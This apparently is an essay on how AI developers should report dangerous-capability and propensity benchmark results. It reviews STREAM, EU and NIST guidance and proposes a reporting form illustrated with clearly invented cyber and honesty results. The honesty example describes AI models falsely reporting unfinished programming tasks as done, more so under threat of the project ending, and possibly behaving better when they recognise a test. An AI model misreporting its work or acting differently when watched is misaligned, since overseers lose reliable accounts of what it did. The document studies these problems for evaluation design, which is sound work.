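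In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft US guidance, also voluntary, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In July, AI institutes from nine countries and the EU built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for people who build benchmarks, based on a review of 445 benchmarks.

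| | Difficulty of the tasks | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | whether the example question is representative "in terms of difficulty and threat relevance" | a human baseline, or a reason for omitting it |
| European Commission | no field | "how the scores compare to human baselines (where applicable)" |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | "intended difficulty", and whether the range of difficulty suits the purpose | useful when comparing AI with alternatives |
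| Bean and colleagues | no item | no item |

The network's guidance comes closest, but it doesn't suggest a scale for stating difficulty. It also excludes propensity tests, such as tests of honesty, and mostly doesn't cover cyber ranges, because it refers readers elsewhere for much of what they need to test agents.

STREAM includes a sample answer in which a company places its example question at the 54th percentile of difficulty within the test. A reader learns little from this about how hard the test is, because even a very easy test has a question at its 54th percentile.

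Other STREAM criteria cover difficulty indirectly. A company has to describe the answer format and, for full credit, explain how it chose the questions if it used only some of them, and state any limits on time or tokens. Under the EU code, it also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which would give an expert some idea of how hard the tasks are.

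Bean and colleagues want a benchmark's items to represent the whole range of tasks. They point out that a mathematics competition without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so its results don't predict how models handle larger numbers. In a worked example about school mathematics problems, they also suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues did. Those ratings would state how difficult each problem is, but Bean and colleagues did not add them to the checklist.

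Actual reports contain even less. Of the 445 benchmark papers, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published all three reports before the standard existed. None included an example question, so none met the one criterion that calls for a statement about difficulty.

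### Two models that both scored 59%

One of these reports shows how much scores can depend on the answer format. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to find all the correct answers. When it tested the two models that way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

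Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference in results. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

A human baseline can mislead in a similar way. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and perhaps matched them on the other three. But Reed and colleagues note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

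### A reporting form

The 1993 speech tests, with their common hub and optional spokes, suggest a form that would prevent such misreadings. The table fills it in for two tests. **Both tests, the four models in them and all their results are invented.**

| Field | Cyber test (invented) | Honesty test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | breaking into prepared networks | falsely reporting that a programming task is finished |
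| Fixed conditions | no safeguards, 5 million tokens, one attempt, no defenders | normal safeguards, one attempt, no instructions about honesty |
| Common test | 60 private tasks | 600 private tasks |
| Difficulty bands | tasks that take professionals under 1 hour, 1–8 hours or over 8 hours | sets in which the model can finish 90%, 50% or none of the tasks |
| Side tests | ten times the tokens; a description of the flaw; active defenders | a rule to admit failure; a warning that failure will end the project; tasks copied from real use |
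| Human baseline | three professionals attempt each task | programmers write 100 reports on impossible tasks |
| Target difficulty | 10% short, 30% medium, 60% long tasks | 70%, 20% and 10% from the three bands |

Every model takes the common test under the fixed conditions, and each side test changes one condition. In the honesty test, the evaluators adjust task length to each model's skill so that a band means the same thing for strong and weak models.

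Reporting results in bands also has a precedent in the speech tests. In a side test on adapting to a speaker's voice, Kubala and colleagues had each person read 100 sentences and reported separate error rates for sentences 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100. An average over all 100 would have hidden how quickly the recognizer adapted.

### A lower score on a harder cyber test

Suppose a company announces in March that its model A solves 60% of its cyber tasks, and in September that model B solves 51%. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that model B is less dangerous, because the company replaced many of the easy tasks with harder ones between the two announcements. The 100 tasks included 50 short, 35 medium and 15 long ones in March, and 20 short, 40 medium and 40 long ones in September.

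| Invented results | Model A | Model B | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Percentage the company would have published** | **60%** | **51%** | – |
| Common test: short tasks | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Common test: medium tasks | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Common test: long tasks | 5% | 20% | 55% |
| Common test: all tasks | 45% | 58% | 77% |
| Side test: ten times the tokens | 48% | 72% | – |
| Side test: description of the flaw | 67% | 78% | – |
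| Side test: active defenders | 25% | 40% | – |
| Adjusted to the target difficulty | 24% | 40% | 67% |

Model B scores higher than Model A in every band, so the published score fell because the test was harder. To get B's adjusted score, the company weights B's score in each band by the target mix: 0.1 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 39.5%.

The side tests add information missing from both published percentages. Using ten times as many tokens raises B's score by 14 points but A's by only 3, so a small token budget would understate the difference between them. Active defenders reduce both scores by about 20 points, which matters to anyone estimating the risk to a company that monitors its network.

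The human baseline is the most expensive part of this form. If an attempt takes 30 minutes on a short task, 3 hours on a medium one and 16 hours on a long one, three attempts at each of the 60 tasks, each by a different person, take 1,170 hours. At $200 an hour, the basic pay in one of STREAM's sample answers, that comes to $234,000, with long tasks accounting for 82% of it.

A company could instead cut the cost to $90,000 by timing people on five of the 20 long tasks and asking experts to estimate the rest. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so a task listed at 10 hours might belong in the middle band. The form should therefore mark which times are estimates. Companies could also share the cost of the baseline, which they need to pay for only once while the common test stays in use. Even $90,000 may be too much for a small developer. McCaslin and colleagues accept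 cost as a reason for having no human baseline if the company explains it and offers another comparison, such as the score of a more capable model.

The adjusted score, however, looks more precise than it is. With only 20 tasks in each band, the 95% confidence interval for B's 40% runs from about 27% to 52%. That interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the test includes, but the score also depends on the mix of tasks the company chose as its target. With a target of 30% short, 40% medium and 30% long tasks, B's adjusted score would have been 58.5%.

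Model B's lead over A changes much less, from about 16 points to 14. The adjusted scores are therefore better evidence that B is more capable than A than they are evidence of how often B would succeed in a real attack. A company should always publish an adjusted score with its interval, the target mix and the results by band.

### When the question is whether a model crosses a threshold

One objection is that safety thresholds concern absolute capability. A model that can break into a hardened system is dangerous, whatever its average on some mixture of tasks. This is a good reason not to set a threshold in terms of an adjusted average.

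For a threshold about difficult attacks, the relevant results are those on the long tasks with strong elicitation. Suppose B solves four of the 20 long tasks with the standard budget and nine with ten times as many tokens. If the likely attackers could afford the extra tokens, the result to use is nine of 20. Similarly, the EU code requires companies to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

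But a score of nine out of 20 is alarming only because each of the 20 tasks takes a professional more than eight hours. So anyone who sets a threshold for absolute capability still has to state how difficult the tasks are, even if they don't have to adjust the score.

Human times also provide a reference that stays the same as models improve. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with other models can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which a worrying level of ability starts to look normal as the comparison models become more capable.

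Some safety arguments do depend on comparing models. The EU code allows a company to argue that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the company based this argument on cyber scores, 60% for A and 51% for B would seem to support it, but the results on the common test would contradict it.

### What a company can keep secret

Companies have good reasons not to publish dangerous tasks, but they can fill in most of this form without doing so. An attacker learns very little from the fact that 20 of 60 tasks take a professional more than eight hours. A description of the network and its flaw would help an attacker much more, and would also contaminate the test for later models. Reed and colleagues argue that a company can publish a single example and still keep many of the benefits of a private test.

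Reporting results by difficulty band is harder for biology evaluations. If the bands correspond to steps in making a weapon, even the results alone could show readers where the model would be most helpful. In that case, the company could publish broader bands without naming the steps.

STREAM allows a company to withhold sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, whose statement then appears in the report. For a difficulty claim, that party should see the tasks and the individual human times, since it can't check the bands from a summary.

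Companies that follow the EU code give the AI Office their full report, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also preserves commercial confidentiality. Regulators can therefore examine how difficult a test is even if the public can't, though other researchers would still have to trust the regulators' judgment.

### Two models that are both 97% honest

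In the invented honesty test, a model works on a programming task and then reports whether it finished. Two companies each announce that their model was honest 97% of the time. The first company used mostly tasks its model could finish, with 80% from the easiest band, 15% from the middle band and 5% impossible tasks. The second company's test had 10%, 50% and 40% in the same three groups.

| Invented results (share of false reports) | Model C | Model D |
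|---|---|---|
| **Honesty score the company would have published** | **97%** | **97%** |
| Common test: model can finish 90% of the tasks | 1% | 0% |
| Common test: model can finish 50% | 8% | 2% |
| Common test: model can finish none | 20% | 5% |
| Impossible tasks with a rule to admit failure | 9% | 2% |
| Impossible tasks with a warning that failure will end the project | 14% | 6% |
| Impossible tasks copied from real use | 31% | 18% |
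| Adjusted to the target difficulty | 4.3% | 0.9% |

On impossible tasks, C makes four times as many false reports as D. With 200 tasks in each band, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published scores were equal only because D faced many more tasks it couldn't finish.

False reports increase from band to band partly because a model that fails more tasks has more failures to misreport. In the easiest band, C fails 10% of the tasks and makes false reports on 1%, so it misreports 10% of its failures. In the other two bands it misreports 16% and 20% of its failures. This increase is much smaller than the rise from 1% to 20% when false reports are measured as a share of all tasks. The form should therefore state whether a percentage refers to all tasks or only to those the model failed.

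In the human baseline, programmers falsely reported success on 6% of the impossible tasks, about as often as D did. This doesn't make 6% acceptable for an AI model. The baseline is more useful as a check on the test, because a much higher human rate might mean that people had misunderstood what counted as finished.

In the last side test, which uses tasks copied from real use, D's rate of false reports rises from 5% to 18%, perhaps because D recognized the other tasks as a test. If the adjusted scores used this side test's rates for impossible tasks, they would be 5.4% for C and 2.2% for D, so C's rate would be about two and a half times D's instead of almost five times. But real tasks may also be longer or less clear than invented ones, so the side test doesn't show how much of the rise is due to D recognizing invented tasks as a test.

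### Choosing the flattering conditions

D's developer would have a reason to leave that side test out. A form with many fields gives a company more ways to look good. In a cyber test, a company that wants its model to look harmless would choose active defenders, a small budget and a target made up of long tasks. On long tasks alone, B's adjusted score would be 20% instead of 40%. In an honesty test, the same company would choose an easy target and an explicit rule to admit failure.

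STREAM only partly prevents this. It requires a company to report results under other important test conditions or state that it ran no such tests, which makes a bad result harder to hide. But a company can still avoid producing a bad result by not running those tests, and it can get full credit if it explains why it ran none.

Registering choices in advance would help more. For full credit under STREAM, a company has to state whether it registered its interpretation of the results beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. It could register the target mix and the list of side tests the same way. Someone comparing the final report with the registered list would notice a missing side test.

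The most effective protection would be to have outsiders choose the common test and a few compulsory side tests. Kubala and colleagues could do this in 1993 because ARPA had given their committee a mandate. None of the reporting fields above includes a common test that every company must run. Government institutes could design one, but companies would have to agree to use it or regulators would have to require it.

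The organizers would also need to replace a common test from time to time, because companies would learn to train for it and models would eventually solve nearly all of it. Before retiring the old version, they could link it to the new one by running several models on both.
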